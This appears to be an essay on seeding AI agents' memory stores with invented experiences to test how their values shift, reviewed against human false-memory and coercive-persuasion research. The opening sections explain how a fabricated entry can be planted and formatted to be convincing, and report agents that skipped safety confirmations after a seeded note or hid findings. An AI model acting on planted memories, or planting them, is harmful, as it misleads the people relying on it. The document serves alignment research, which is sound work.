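# What research on false memories and coercive persuasion in people suggests about seeding the memories of AI agents

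## Why compare an AI agent's memory with human memory?

A memory-bearing agent is an AI model that can act through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages, and that keeps a record to read in later sessions. Because the record is mostly ordinary text, researchers studying how far the agent's values can shift may write part of it themselves, giving the agent a past that never happened, and then watch how it behaves.

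From the 1970s, psychologists altered what volunteers remembered of an event, and by the 1990s they were leading some volunteers to remember whole events that had never happened. In the 1950s, psychiatrists and psychologists had also studied prisoners whose Chinese captors had pressed them to change their beliefs. Both groups of researchers wanted to know how many people changed, how much pressure it took and how long the change lasted. Researchers now have the same questions about agents. How well the findings about people apply to agents depends on what caused the changes in people and on how an agent's memory works.

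### How an agent remembers

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change between conversations. Any other information it has about a task is in the context window, the text it processes before responding, and that text disappears when the session ends. A memory store keeps information between sessions as notes, transcripts or summaries, and software puts some of it back into the window next time.

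Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes the arrangement as a pair of equations. Slightly simplified, they are:

action = π(*x*, R(*M*, *x*), *g*)

new *M* = U(*M*, *x*, action, feedback)

Here π is the model with its fixed weights, *x* is the latest input, *M* is the memory store and *g* is the agent's current goals. R reads from the store and U rewrites it. Both leave things out, because R fetches only part of the store and U may summarise, merge or delete entries. The agent's actions affect what it writes to the store, which affects its later actions, so, as Du points out, a single bad entry can pollute the store for many steps.

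*Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes several routes by which text gets from the store to the model. The software loads some files in full before the agent starts. For other files, it loads only a name and a short description, and the agent opens the full file if it judges the file relevant. Some systems search a large store for passages that resemble the current request. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, combines these routes. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the agent keeps notes on corrections and preferences, along with an index file. Each session loads the first 200 lines or the first 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, and the agent opens the detailed notes when it needs them.

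Suppose an agent does the bookkeeping for a small charity, and an experimenter wants to know whether a bad experience could make it less candid. The experimenter adds an entry to the agent's memory store: "12 March. Told the director about a double payment. She ended the project that afternoon and two people lost their jobs. Nobody had asked me to look." None of this happened. The entry is a seeded memory, which an experimenter writes and presents to the agent as its own past. Planting it takes no special access. Claude Code's notes are plain text that anyone with the files can edit, and in the system that Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes, the developer's own application holds the store and handles every request to read it. To make the entry convincing, the experimenter would still have to match the format, since Claude Code records the time of writing on notes that the agent saves with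 a standard header.

A week later the charity's treasurer starts a new session. If the entry is near the top of the index, it loads into the context window. If it is on line 300, it does not load, and the experiment fails without anyone noticing. With the memory tool, an automatic instruction directs the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else. The model then lists the files and opens one, and the application returns the text. Either way, the model receives one long sequence, which Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, write as the system's instructions, the memories, the description of the available tool and the user's request, joined end to end.

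The treasurer asks for a quarterly summary, and the ledger shows a payment of £4,000 entered twice. The agent may flag this or leave it out. It can't use its weights to check the note's account of 12 March, because the note is its only record of that day. A person who heard the same story about a forgotten afternoon could at least search their own memory. The agent can only judge whether the note is plausible and relevant here. It may well read the note and flag the payment anyway, because Anthropic describes such notes as context, with no guarantee that the model will follow them.

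One omission would prove little, because the agent might have left the payment out anyway. To account for this, Dabas and colleagues ran each task with no memories, with neutral memories and with biased ones. The neutral memories matched the biased ones in format, length and level of detail. For the bookkeeper, a matching neutral memory might be an equally long note about a broken printer.

### What seeding can prove

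The worry behind such experiments is that agents are tested too early. Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that models with memories will accumulate new beliefs and behaviours, and that their effective alignment (roughly, how closely their behaviour matches what their developers intended) may change as a result. Developers examine a model before release, when its memory is empty or nearly so. They cannot wait for months of use to fill it, so seeding it offers a short cut. The argument goes that if the worst memories experimenters can devise barely change an agent's values, ordinary experience should change them less.

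The argument has a gap because experimenters test the worst memories they can think of, not the worst possible ones. The largest shift they find is therefore a lower bound on what memories can do. It is an upper bound on the effect of ordinary experience only if nothing in ordinary experience is stronger than the strongest memory they tried. A large shift is informative without that assumption, but a small shift is evidence that ordinary experience has little effect only to the extent that the memories tried were strong.

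A memory of a routine chore can lead an agent to act unsafely, though someone asked to invent the worst memory for an agent would probably choose cruelty or betrayal. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told the agent during low-stakes file clean-ups that it need not keep asking for confirmation, and the agent made a note of this. In later simulated high-stakes tasks, two Claude models acted without the necessary check in 35 to 81% of episodes, compared with almost none without the note. A search limited to horrific memories would have missed this. Such memories might even work less well, because a model can notice text that does not belong. In *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026), the agent kept stray passages of *Moby-Dick* out of its notes but saved plausible wrong details as fact. Zou did not test lurid invented memories, so applying this result to them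 is an inference.

A more systematic search helps to estimate the upper bound of the effect. Dabas and colleagues had one model write the memories, tested them on a target model, scored the effect and fed the score back to the first model, with four attempts for each scenario. They describe the result as a stress test under worst-case scenarios, which suits this purpose. However, the search began from one starting point and covered only short sets of five or six memories.

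A seeding experiment can also show no effect because the seeded entry never reached the model. When Zhang and colleagues renamed a file of rules to a name that Claude Code does not look for, the agent went from following the rules in all four runs to following them in none on several tasks. In a seeding experiment, the same failure would look like resistance to the seeded memory. Experimenters need to confirm that the model received the entry before they interpret the result.

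The hardest objection to meet is that synthetic memories lack the history of real ones. In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen proposes synthetic memory banks as a test but doubts that they can stand in for real ones. Entries in a real store have survived months of writing, rereading and pruning, and some may be there because they were especially likely to be copied. An experimenter can match the size of such a store without reproducing the process that produced it. A commenter on the post took nearly the opposite view, that with the weights fixed, text that turns a current model into a schemer would be hard to find even with a search far more hostile than anything in normal use. Both views could be right if scheming is hard to induce and narrower failings are easy. The result from Liang and colleagues fits that reading, though it concerns carelessness,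 not scheming.

"Barely moved" refers only to behaviour on the tasks in the test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that behavioural tests can show the limits of a model's behaviour only under the conditions they cover.

The human studies are therefore a useful source of memories to try seeding in AI agents, because they show which kinds of suggestion influenced people, including some unexpected ones.

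### Two bodies of human evidence

In the misinformation effect, people who receive misleading information about an event change what they later report about it. Memory implantation goes further, with an experimenter using suggestion to lead a person to remember a whole event that never happened. Psychologists reserve "false memory" for the experience of remembering something that did not occur, and "false belief" for accepting that it happened without any sense of remembering it. Many explanations involve source monitoring, which is judging where a remembered item came from. None of these terms transfers automatically to agents. A seeded memory is a piece of text, and finding it in a store does not settle whether the agent "remembers" anything. Computer science also has no settled usage. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies "false memory" to stored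 experience that may be accurate but that an agent carries into a setting where it no longer fits, as when a driving system uses American habits on British roads.

The other literature concerns thought reform, the Chinese Communist programme of remoulding beliefs through confession, criticism and group pressure. It is popularly known in the West as "brainwashing", but the psychologist Edgar Schein preferred "coercive persuasion", by which he meant changing the beliefs of people who are physically or socially unable to leave. The most important distinction here is between compliance, which is doing or saying what the captor demands, and conversion, which is coming to believe it. A signed confession is evidence of compliance but not necessarily of conversion. Similarly, an agent that does what a seeded note implies may not believe the note.

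Much of the appeal of experimenting on an AI agent is that the experimenter can combine strong material with a control group, which neither literature on people did. Memory researchers had control groups, but ethics limited them to mild suggestions. The captors in China and Korea applied extreme pressure, but researchers mostly had to rely on interviews after the captives' release, with no comparable group whom the captors had left alone.

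Comparing such different studies requires common measures, illustrated here with invented figures for the bookkeeping agent. Suppose the agent omits the double payment in 8 of 100 sessions with the neutral note and in 30 of 100 with the seeded note. *Susceptibility* is the share of people, models or trials in which an influence attempt produces a change, here 30 − 8 = 22 in 100. *Dosage* is how much suggestion the experimenter gives, measured in repetitions, sessions, sources, or the number and share of memory entries. One seeded entry in a store of 20 is a dose of 5%. If four seeded entries in 20 raise the omissions to 48 in 100, susceptibility at a dose of 20% is 40 in 100. *Durability* is how long the change lasts after the influence stops, and whether correction removes it. Suppose the experimenter deletes the seeded entries, and ten sessions later the agent still omits the payment 14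 times in 100, six above the baseline. If those six are not due to chance, they must come from what the agent wrote in its own notes while the seeded entries were there, because its weights never changed.

Susceptibility means something slightly different for people and for AI agents. If 22% of volunteers accept a false detail, some people accepted it and others didn't, whereas if one model changes in 22% of sessions, the same system changed in some sessions and not in others.

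### Which human findings could hold for an agent?

Designers of agents borrowed the terms "episodic" and "semantic" memory from cognitive psychology, as the survey by Du shows, but a shared label does not make a text file behave like a brain. A better way to judge whether a finding about people applies to agents is to ask what causes it in people. The cause may lie in how memories are stored, in learned habits of response, or in the body.

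**Storage** covers how a system keeps and labels information. People often remember a detail but forget who told them. An agent's store can also lose the source if its entries have no field for it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, describe agents that read posts during background checks, save the content without its source, and later present it as their own knowledge. Other systems with similar storage could do the same, and inspecting the design can often predict this. Inspection can also predict when a human finding will not carry over to an agent. People who study a list of related words often "remember" a related word that was not on it. The agent Zou tested never did, which Zou attributes to the store being unable to return a word that was never written to it.

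**Learned habits of response** are patterns of behavior that a model may have picked up from human writing. Novels, memoirs and court transcripts are full of people who grow bitter after unfair treatment or defend a confession once they have made it. A model could reproduce these patterns without the feelings behind them. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* reports that agents whose work a manager kept rejecting without explanation expressed slightly less faith in the legitimacy of the system. The proposed explanation is that the agents had learned this from people writing about their jobs, which is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate that cause. No one could have deduced the result beforehand, because neither human studies nor a diagram of a model's memory store can show whether the model absorbed a habit, and later training may have weakened or reversed it. Only testing models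 can settle these cases, and the answer for one model may not hold for the next.

Some findings about people depend on **the body**, through sleep, hunger, pain, hormones or changes at synapses. An agent has none of these, even if one of its processes is named after them. Zou's agent rewrites its memory every simulated night and forgets along a curve that Zou modelled on human data, but it forgets because a program deletes details when the file grows too large.

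Many findings about people have more than one cause, and each cause must be assessed separately to see whether it applies to AI agents. A prisoner who has gone three nights without sleep may give in because exhaustion has impaired his judgement, which cannot happen to an agent. But a seeded note that describes three sleepless nights could still lead a model to respond as exhausted people do in the texts it learned from. It would take an experiment to find out whether models have learned this habit.

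## How does misleading information change what people report?

Most experiments on the misinformation effect follow three steps. Volunteers watch an event, usually a crime or a road accident shown on film or slides. They then answer questions about the event or read an account of it, and for some of them this material contains a wrong detail. Finally, everyone takes a memory test, and the experimenter compares the people given the wrong detail with a control group.

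The bookkeeping agent's note was its only record of 12 March, but these volunteers saw the event themselves. Their reports can therefore draw on both the false detail and whatever they remember of the event. Psychologists have argued for decades about what happens to that original memory.

### The early experiments

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going, varying only the verb in the question. Students who read that the cars "smashed into" each other gave an average of 40.8 miles per hour. The averages were 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The students had little idea of the real speeds. Their average estimate was 37.7 miles per hour for a crash staged at 20, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two staged at 40. The verb may only have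 swayed the answers of students who were wavering between 30 and 40.

Loftus and Palmer then tested whether the verb could change the memory as well as the answer. They showed 150 students a film of another crash, then asked fifty of them the "smashed" question, fifty the "hit" question and fifty nothing about speed. A week later they asked all the students whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of the group not asked about speed. Susceptibility, measured as the difference between the "smashed" group and the group not asked about speed, was 10 in 50, or 20%.

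Students who had guessed higher speeds reported glass more often, but their guesses did not explain the whole difference between the "smashed" and "hit" groups. Among students who had guessed 6 to 10 miles per hour, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people see and what they learn afterwards merge into one memory. The results also fit a weaker explanation, that a student who vaguely recalls a violent crash may tick "yes" because violent crashes usually break glass.

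Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, tested memory for a detail that people could plainly get right or wrong. They showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red Datsun stops at a junction, turns and knocks down a pedestrian. About half saw a stop sign and the rest saw a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the sign. For 100 of the students, this question named the wrong sign. After 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students saw pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before. Of those whose question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong one, which is worse than guessing.

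That gap of 34 points overstates the harm, because the accurate question probably helped the people who read it. A second experiment, with 90 people, included a question that mentioned no sign. Of the 30 people who answered that version, 19 later chose correctly, compared with 13 of the 30 who read the wrong sign, a difference of 20 points. Slides of a different accident, with altered details such as a shovel instead of skis, produced a gap of about 15 points.

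The basic result has held up well. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), covers 480 studies from 1975 to 2025 with 59,079 participants. The average effect was 0.735 standard deviations, which puts the typical misled person below about 77% of the control group if scores follow a bell curve. But the effects varied so much between studies that the meta-analysis suggests treating "the misinformation effect" as a family of related phenomena. There is therefore no single rate of human susceptibility to compare an agent's results with.

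### What happens to the original memory?

People might choose the wrong sign to please the experimenter. Loftus, Miller and Burns checked for this by telling the 90 people in their second experiment what the study was about, then asking which sign they had seen and which their questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled people who had chosen the wrong sign, only two (12%) now said they remembered the right one. This is evidence against politeness alone as the explanation, but 17 people is a small sample, and someone who had gone along with the questionnaire might not want to admit it.

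If people are sincere, there are three main explanations. The false detail may overwrite the original memory. Both versions may survive, with people unable to tell which one they saw. Or people may never have stored the original detail, and so accept the false one. The third explanation is plausible for the road signs. When Loftus, Miller and Burns asked another 90 people to fill in a sketch of the accident, only 45% put in the right sign, although more than half did when the sketch included a car that drew attention to the junction.

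In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the usual test cannot separate these explanations, and they changed the answer choices. Suppose people see a man with a hammer and later read that he had a screwdriver. The usual test offers a choice between hammer and screwdriver. McCloskey and Zaragoza offered a choice between hammer and wrench, a tool that nobody had seen or read about.

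An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that in each group of 100 people, 40 store the hammer in memory and 60 do not. In the control group, the 40 choose the hammer and half of the 60 guess it, so 70 are right on either test. In the misled group, 50 people store the screwdriver, of whom 20 had already stored the hammer and 30 had not. Those 30 choose the screwdriver whenever the test offers it, and people with no memory of either option guess. The score then depends on how the 20 people who stored both tools answer.

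| The 20 people who took in both tools | Correct on "hammer or screwdriver?" | Correct on "hammer or wrench?" |
|---|---|---|
| trust what they saw | 55 | 70 |
| cannot tell which tool they saw | 45 | 70 |
| have lost the hammer | 35 | 60 |

Misled people score below the control group's 70 on the usual test even when nobody's memory has changed. On the modified test, they score lower only if they have lost the memory of the hammer or can no longer retrieve it. McCloskey and Zaragoza found no difference between misled and control groups on the modified test. They concluded that misinformation does not affect the original memory, and that people report the false detail because they have no memory of the true one or because they trust the experimenter's version over their own.

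Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that the modified test was not sensitive enough. The invented figures partly support this: 20 people lose their memory of the hammer, but the score drops by only 10 because half of them guess correctly. The test could therefore easily miss a small loss. They cited William Benzing's repeat of the experiment, in which people spread points across four options according to their confidence. Misled people did worse even when the false detail was not among the options, though the effect was much smaller than on the usual test. Benzing's study was an undergraduate thesis, but later work agrees with it. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) cites a 1994 meta-analysis that found a small but reliable effect on the modified test.

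Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar also cited answers that blended what people saw with what they later read. In one set of studies, people saw a green car, read that it was blue, and then picked its colour from a wheel of 30 shades. Some chose a bluish green, which they had neither seen nor read about. A test that offers only hammer or wrench would miss this kind of change. McCloskey and Zaragoza could answer that people remember both colours and choose a compromise. The main evidence against that is how firmly people insist on the blended colour, but their confidence is only weak evidence of what they have stored in memory.

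A recent replication narrowed the dispute but did not end it. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus (2026), showed people a car accident made in the video game Grand Theft Auto, followed by statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled people again did worse. The effect shrank but remained when people chose from four options and could bet points on their answers, so a wish to satisfy the experimenter explains part of it. When the team showed the misleading version first and the original event second, the effect disappeared. This fits the idea that later information overwrites or blocks earlier information better than the idea that people report the false detail because it is more active in memory. Wiechert and colleagues warn that the change of order may itself have produced the result.

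In 1985, Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar doubted that anyone could establish whether misleading information erases the original memory, because no test can rule out an intact trace that the person cannot reach. Research on agents avoids this difficulty because an experimenter can open the memory store and see whether the original entry is still there, whether a later summary replaced it, or whether the agent never wrote it down.

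### Mistaking the source

If both versions survive, people need some way to tell them apart. The framework in *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) starts from the idea that memories are not labelled with their origin, so people have to work it out each time they remember.

Suppose a volunteer saw the hammer and then read about the screwdriver. As she reads, she pictures the scene, so she stores an image of a screwdriver as well as the word. When the experimenter later asks which tool the man was holding, a screwdriver comes to mind. She judges, usually quickly and without noticing, where this memory came from. According to the summary of the framework in Loterre, a database of scientific terms, memories of things people perceived tend to hold more detail about sights, places, times and feelings, while memories of things they imagined tend to hold more traces of the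 thinking involved. If her image of the screwdriver is vivid enough, she takes it for something she saw. She could also reason more slowly, perhaps recalling that the written account mentioned tools, but she may not do so unless the question or her own purpose gives her a reason to.

On this account, errors should be more common when two sources resemble each other and less common when a test makes people think about sources. Experiments support both predictions. Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson found in 1989 that the misinformation effect disappeared when they asked people where each item came from instead of giving them an ordinary recognition test. The following year, Lindsay told people that the written story contained no correct answers to the test, so anyone who still gave a detail from the story had presumably mistaken it for something in the slides. Higham (2017) lists this among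 the experiments in which the effect survived a warning, specifically when the two sources were similar.

However, Blank and Launay cite several experiments in which people often claimed to have seen the suggested detail even when the test asked them where it came from. Some people therefore report the false detail because they never thought about its source, while others think about the source but get it wrong.

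### Recalling a word that was never there

People can also supply the false detail themselves. In 1959 James Deese gave people lists of related words and found that they often recalled a related word that was missing. Roediger and McDermott revived the method in *Creating False Memories* (1995), and it is now called the DRM task after the three researchers. One list includes "bed", "rest" and "awake" but leaves out "sleep". When people wrote down the words they remembered right after studying each 12-word list, they included the missing word 40% of the time. In a second experiment with more lists, the rate was 55%, and on a later recognition test people accepted the missing words about as often as the words they had studied.

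These rates vary widely between lists, as Stadler, Roediger and McDermott found in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* when they tested 36 lists designed to produce the error. With the strongest lists, 60% or more of participants made the error. *Tricks of Memory* reports that trying to avoid it helps little, and describes the illusion as a natural result of a mind that draws inferences from what it takes in.

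A leading explanation is fuzzy-trace theory, which Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed. It holds that a person who reads a list stores both a verbatim trace of particular words and the gist, a general sense that the words were about sleeping. The verbatim trace fades sooner. "Sleep" fits the gist better than almost any word on the list, so people accept it unless a verbatim memory leads them to reject it. A rival explanation, based on source monitoring, is that reading "bed" and "rest" makes people think of "sleep", and they later mistake the thought for a word they read. The two explanations are hard to separate because a list with a strong theme also tends to bring the missing word to mind.

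Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) report in *The history of an idea*, a review of the field, that studies have found little relationship between falling for misinformation and making this mistake. Resistance to one kind of memory error is therefore poor evidence of resistance to another.

### What protects people?

A false detail is more likely to change what people recall if they don't immediately notice that it conflicts with what they saw. Psychologists call this the discrepancy detection principle, and it helps to explain why timing matters. Loftus, Miller and Burns, in their third experiment, with 648 students, asked the misleading question either right after the slides or just before the test, which came between 20 minutes and a week after the slides. Among misled students, 46% chose the right sign when the question came early, compared with 31.5% when it came late. In the late condition,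 students who were wrong were more confident than those who were right.

By then the memory of the sign had faded, so there was less for the false detail to conflict with. But the late question was also fresher at the test. Loftus, Miller and Burns acknowledged that a better design would have varied the two intervals separately, but said they were already using up their department's supply of student volunteers.

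People who notice a conflict may still decide that the written account is right and they are wrong. People may accept even glaring errors. In 1979 Loftus reported that people rejected blatantly false details, and that meeting one made them warier of subtler ones. Neither finding held up when O'Donnell and Chan (2025) repeated the study in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected any data. In *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*, Loftus (2025) acknowledged this. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues describe a study in which even people who can recall their own lives in extraordinary detail accepted misinformation as readily as anyone else.

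Warnings work better. Higham explains that a warning given before the misinformation lets people look out for the false detail as they read, although Loftus, Sutton and colleagues report that the benefit fades after long delays. Researchers long doubted that warnings given afterwards worked. In a 1982 experiment, telling people that an inexperienced police cadet had written the account helped only if they were told before reading it.

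Blank and Launay pooled 25 studies that warned people after the misinformation, immediately before the test, and found that such warnings are surprisingly effective. They measured the misinformation effect by dividing the control group's odds of a correct answer by the misled group's odds, so that a ratio of 1 means no effect. Warnings cut the ratio from 3.40 to 1.47, which Blank and Launay express as a reduction to 43% of its original size. That undersells the warnings, because even a perfect one would leave a ratio of 1, which is 29% of 3.40. The percentages of correct answers are easier to interpret:

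| | Control group | Misled group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 74.7% | 51.5% | 23.2 points |
| Warning before the test | 71.4% | 63.3% | 8.1 points |

After the warning, about a third of the gap between misled people and the control group remained. The gap shrank mostly because misled people did better, but the control group also did slightly worse, perhaps because the warning made them doubt accurate memories too.

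A warning just before the test comes too late to affect what people stored, so it can only help them find or report something that is already there. On a test with two options, a warned person could get the right answer without remembering it, just by rejecting the suggested one. But around 40% of the results for original details came from recall tests, where people had to produce the right answer themselves, and the effect that remained after a warning was about the same size there. In many cases, then, the true detail must have survived rather than been overwritten. The remaining gap could come from memories that were lost, or from confusion that a warning does not clear up.

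The most effective warnings told people that the experimenters had planted false details and explained why. No significant misinformation effect remained after these warnings, but only three studies used them, and their advantage over other warnings was borderline under stricter statistical assumptions. Discrediting the source of the false account worked no better than other warnings, and neither did pointing out the exact error, at least in the studies that Blank and Launay pooled. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues cite later experiments by Higham's team in which warnings about particular items worked much better than general ones.

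A police interviewer rarely knows which of a witness's details are false, so the warning has to be general. Jessica Karanian and colleagues tested warnings in a setting closer to a criminal case, where witnesses give their account more than once. Warnings before and after the misinformation both improved accuracy, according to Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020). Participants saw the event and later heard the misinformation. During the test, brain scans of those who had been warned showed more activity in visual regions and less in auditory ones. The source-monitoring framework would predict this pattern if warned participants were searching for what they had seen and giving less weight to what they had heard.

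## How often can a whole false event be implanted?

The people who wrongly remembered a yield sign had seen a car stop at a junction, but people in memory implantation studies have no true version of the event to compare with the false one. Published estimates of how many come to remember the false event range from 0% to 70%, and researchers have drawn figures of 35% and 4% from the same set of interviews. Much of the variation comes from disagreement about what counts as remembering.

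### Lost in the mall

In the best-known experiment, described in *The Formation of False Memories*, Loftus and Pickrell (1995) paired each of 24 volunteers with a relative who knew about their childhood. They asked each relative for three true stories from when the volunteer was between four and six, excluding family legends and anything painful. The relatives also described where the family used to shop and who went along, and confirmed that the volunteer had not been lost in a mall at about age five.

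The experimenters used these details to write a fourth story. One woman read that when she was five, she went to a K-Mart with her family, ran ahead to get in line for a blueberry ICEE and got lost, and that one of them found her crying to an elderly woman. In every version, the child is lost for a long time in a mall or large shop, cries, gets help from an elderly woman and rejoins the family.

Volunteers received all four stories in a booklet and wrote what they remembered of each, or that they did not remember it. Interviewers then questioned them twice, at intervals of one to two weeks. The interviewers were friendly but pressed for details, and encouraged people to try to remember more before the next session. They revealed only at the end that one story was false, and asked the volunteers which it was.

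In the booklet, seven of the 24 participants claimed to remember at least part of the false event. One changed her mind at the first interview, and the other six (25% of the 24) kept to their accounts. Their false memories were less clear than their true ones. On a clarity scale from 1 to 10, five of the six rated their true memories 6.3 on average in both interviews. They rated the false memory 2.8 on average in the first interview and 3.6 in the second.

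When they learned that one story was invented, 19 of the 24 participants correctly picked the mall story. That doesn't prove they had never believed it, because some chose it by elimination. One woman reasoned that she knew the other three events had happened, "so it had to be that mall one", and then insisted she remembered walking around the dressing rooms.

Six people out of 24 is a weak basis for a rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 45%. The "partial" memories also included speculation about how the event might have happened. Loftus and Pickrell made no claim about percentages and offered the result only as an "existence proof". Lawyers, expert witnesses and textbooks have since used it to support much stronger claims.

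### Thirty per cent, on average

The results of later studies can't simply be averaged, because each research team defined a false memory in its own way. Some accepted a person's statement that they remembered the event, while others required new details or a high enough self-rating. For *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) obtained transcripts of 423 final interviews about events such as a hot-air balloon ride or a spilled punch bowl at a wedding, and had raters score them all on one scheme. The raters mainly judged how far the person accepted the event, how much they added to the story and how much they pictured it.

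| Category | What the transcript showed | Share of 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Robust false memory | High acceptance, with at least moderate imagery and added detail | 11.1% |
| Full false memory | Moderate acceptance, with at least moderate imagery and added detail | 10.8% |
| Partial false memory | Moderate acceptance, with some imagery and some added detail | 8.5% |
| Accepted | Some acceptance, but not enough else to count as a memory | 23.0% |
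| Rejected | A strong mental picture, but the person denied remembering the event | 10.4% |
| No memory | No sign of acceptance or of a memory | 36.2% |

About 30% of people had a false memory of some kind, and more than half accepted the event to some degree. The 30% is an average across the conditions researchers ran, including some meant to produce few false memories. The rate was 46% in the conditions that combined the most effective techniques. Four published studies, including Loftus and Pickrell's, could not be recoded because their transcripts were no longer available. The rates originally reported in those studies averaged 39.5%.

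The psychologists Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews, who had reviewed the same literature, put the rate at no more than 15%. Scoboria and colleagues objected that Brewin and Andrews had averaged across very different procedures and treated the result as a general limit. They acknowledge that their own 30% calls for the same caution, because false memories are very rare under some conditions and very common under others.

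### One set of interviews, several rates

In *Lost in the Mall Again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the original experiment in Ireland with 123 people and published the transcripts. They set out their methods and analyses in advance and trained their coders with a written manual. They also asked the participants themselves whether they remembered the event, which Loftus and Pickrell had not done.

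Coders classed a memory as "full" if the person substantially remembered the event, and "partial" if some element of memory was present, "however minor". Speculation alone did not count. They judged that by the second interview ten people had a full memory and 33 had a partial one, 43 in all. The participants' own reports, given just before they learned that any story was false, differed from the coders' judgments.

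| Who judged | What they judged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coders | Full or partial memory | 35% |
| Coders | Full memory only | 8% |
| Participants | "I remember it" | 14% |
| Participants | Do not remember it, but believe it happened | 52% |
| Mock jurors reading 111 of the transcripts | This person remembers it | 39% |

The coders also counted more memories of real events than participants did. At the second interview, they found a memory for 87% of the true stories, while participants claimed to remember 75%. The gap was wider for the false story, where coders counted more than twice as many memories as participants, partly because vague recollection is hard to classify. The coders' agreement with each other was only 0.60 on kappa, a statistic on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

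The 14% represents 17 people, eight of whom had already reported a memory in the booklet, before any interview. Of the 105 who started without one, nine (about 9%) said at the end that they remembered. Another ten people had reported a memory in the booklet but later said that they did not remember, so the final rate alone does not show how many people changed their answers in each direction.

The jurors' 39% is weak evidence that implanted memories convince outsiders, because the jurors were easily convinced. They thought the event had happened in 70% of cases where the participant claimed to remember it, and in 58% of cases where the participant neither remembered nor believed it. Nobody had warned them that some of the stories might be false, so they had little reason to doubt any of them.

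All these figures rest on the assumption that none of the participants had really been lost. The experiment had no control group to test this and relied on the word of a relative. Getting lost in a shop is common, and another 63 people who started the study had to leave because their relative thought it might have happened to them. Murphy and colleagues found three participants who claimed to remember the event from the booklet onwards and still did after learning the truth. Leaving them out lowers the coded rate only from 35% to 33%. However, this check would miss anyone whose real memory surfaced later, or who gave it up when the experimenter said the story was invented.

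### From 35% to 4%

Andrews and Brewin (2024), in *Lost in the Mall?*, used the public transcripts to examine what the 43 people with supposed false memories had described. They divided the story into six core details: being about five, being lost for an extended time, crying, being in the shop that the story named, being found by an older woman, and rejoining the family. Nobody recalled all six. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025), a review of the dispute, reports that people with a "full" memory explicitly recalled 2.7 of the details on average and those with a "partial" memory 1.1.

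Andrews and Brewin argued that researchers should count a false memory only if it includes a minimum of the core details, above all being lost. They also argued that researchers should exclude people who might be describing a real experience, and should consider whether participants themselves say that they remember.

The effect of the main exclusions can be estimated from the published percentages. Two of the ten people with full memories and 19 of the 33 with partial ones did not explicitly recall being lost. Removing only those 21 would leave 22 people, or 18% of the sample. About 22 of the 43 described a related real experience, such as getting lost somewhere else, and removing only them would leave about 21 people, or 17%. The two groups overlap very little, so few people remain after both exclusions. Andrews and Brewin ended with five people, or 4%.

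If people with a related real experience should not have been in the study, the final percentage is slightly too low, because they were removed from the count but not from the total. About 38 of the 123 participants described such an experience. Excluding them from the total gives five people out of 85, or 6%.

Requiring participants to say they were lost may be unfair, because people don't always repeat what an interviewer has just said. In a transcript that Murphy and colleagues reproduce, the interviewer opens by mentioning "the time that you got lost" in a particular shopping centre. Participants who reply by describing a kind old lady may see no need to add that they had been lost. In *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, Murphy and Greene (2025), two members of the original team, raised a related complaint about the other details. By their account, as Drouin and colleagues report it, nobody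 with a full memory mentioned being five years old. They also objected to giving every detail equal weight and ignoring how rich the account was. It would help to count the core details people mention when they recount their true stories. If they often leave some out, the same omissions in the false story can't show that they have no memory of it.

On the second exclusion, Andrews and Brewin say in *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (Scientific American, 2025) that participants clearly distinguished their real experiences from the suggested one. One participant said, "I don't really remember that one", but added that getting lost in the shop "was a regular occurrence". Someone who answers this way has resisted the suggestion, and it would be a mistake to count their real memory as a false one.

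In *Still Lost in the Mall*, Wade, Riesthuis and colleagues, including Loftus (2025), replied that memory is reconstructive, so a false memory should be expected to contain remnants of real ones. They argue that the stricter criteria exclude genuine false memories because they contain these remnants. For example, a woman who was once lost on a beach might draw on the fear she felt there when she falsely remembers being lost in a shopping centre.

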